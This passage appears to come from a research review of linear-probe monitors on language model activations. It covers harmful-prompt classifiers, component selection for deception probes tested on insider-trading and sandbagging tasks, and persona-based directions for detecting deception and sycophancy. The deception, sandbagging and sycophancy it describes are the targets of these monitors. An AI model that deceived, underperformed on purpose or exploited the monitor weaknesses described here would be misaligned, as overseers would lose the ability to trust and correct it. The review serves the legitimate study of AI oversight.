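Asking for a classification helped on Llama and Gemma. Meaningless labels worked about as well as real ones, except when the monitor had to keep false alarms at 1%, where real labels worked better. The gain on Qwen was small, partly because its classifiers were already close to the maximum. The instruction also helped classifiers that combine activations from many positions, as some deployed monitors do.

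The named criterion seems to matter less here than one might expect, as in the planted contests, where naming the wanted feature hardly changed the linear classifier. David and Fomin suggest that asking the model to classify aligns the directions that separate malicious from benign prompts in different datasets. On Gemma, adding the instruction raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.93 for a classifier trained on some sources and tested on another.

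Better transfer is useful, but it does not show that the classifier now uses harmfulness. The malicious prompts and the shared benign pool still come from different sources, so features such as phrasing could separate them. David and Fomin do not claim that the classifier detects real harmfulness. Repeating Wang and colleagues' edits with and without the instruction would test whether the instruction reduces reliance on phrasing.

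### Choosing directions for deception monitors

Deception is harder to monitor from text alone, because a deceptive answer can look like an honest one. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained linear classifiers on Llama-3.1-8B's activations while it played deceptive and honest roles. They tested the classifiers on two tasks about insider trading and one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

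They suspected that the classifier was using directions specific to the role-playing data, so they looked for better ones among the top 100 principal components of the training activations, which are the uncorrelated directions of greatest variance. First they used labelled examples from each new task to pick the components that transferred best, but still fit the classifier's weights only on the role-playing data. A real monitor would not have those labels, so this step only estimates the best performance that choosing components could achieve.

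The researchers then chose components without using any data from the new tasks. A language model read the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast and rated how well it should generalise. They kept the 19 components that received the top rating in each of two runs. The approach is similar to SHIFT, in which a person reads what activates each feature and switches off the irrelevant ones.

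| Classifier | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new task | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new task itself | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The large gap between the first and third rows shows that the role-playing data were enough to fit a good classifier when it was restricted to the right 8 to 15 components. The components that the original classifier weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full representation. Choosing components by their descriptions recovered 78% of the possible gain on the insider-trading report but only 25% on sandbagging. On the other insider-trading task, the original classifier already reached 0.874, which left little room to compare methods. These results come from one model and one training set.

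Directions can also be built from a model's activations as it plays different personas, instead of from the monitor's training set. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B answer the same ten questions as eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each persona and found the principal components of those averages. The first component separated the deceptive personas from the honest ones. They built similar directions for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts.

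They then trained classifiers on one dataset at a time, using only the activations' positions along the first three persona components, and tested them on the others. Across five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, this improved transfer between most pairs. It sometimes lowered performance when the training and test examples came from the same dataset, as we would expect if the discarded directions contained dataset-specific cues. The sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, with transfer good within each but poor between them, so "sycophancy" may cover more than one behaviour.

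The test sets were small, from 22 to 201 examples, so the results for individual pairs are uncertain. Mahadik and Skapars compared the persona components with random directions and with principal components of the datasets, which helps separate the effect of choosing those directions from the effect of using fewer directions. Neither deception study changed one suspected cue in a response while keeping its honesty fixed, so the dataset-specific features that the original classifiers relied on remain unidentified.
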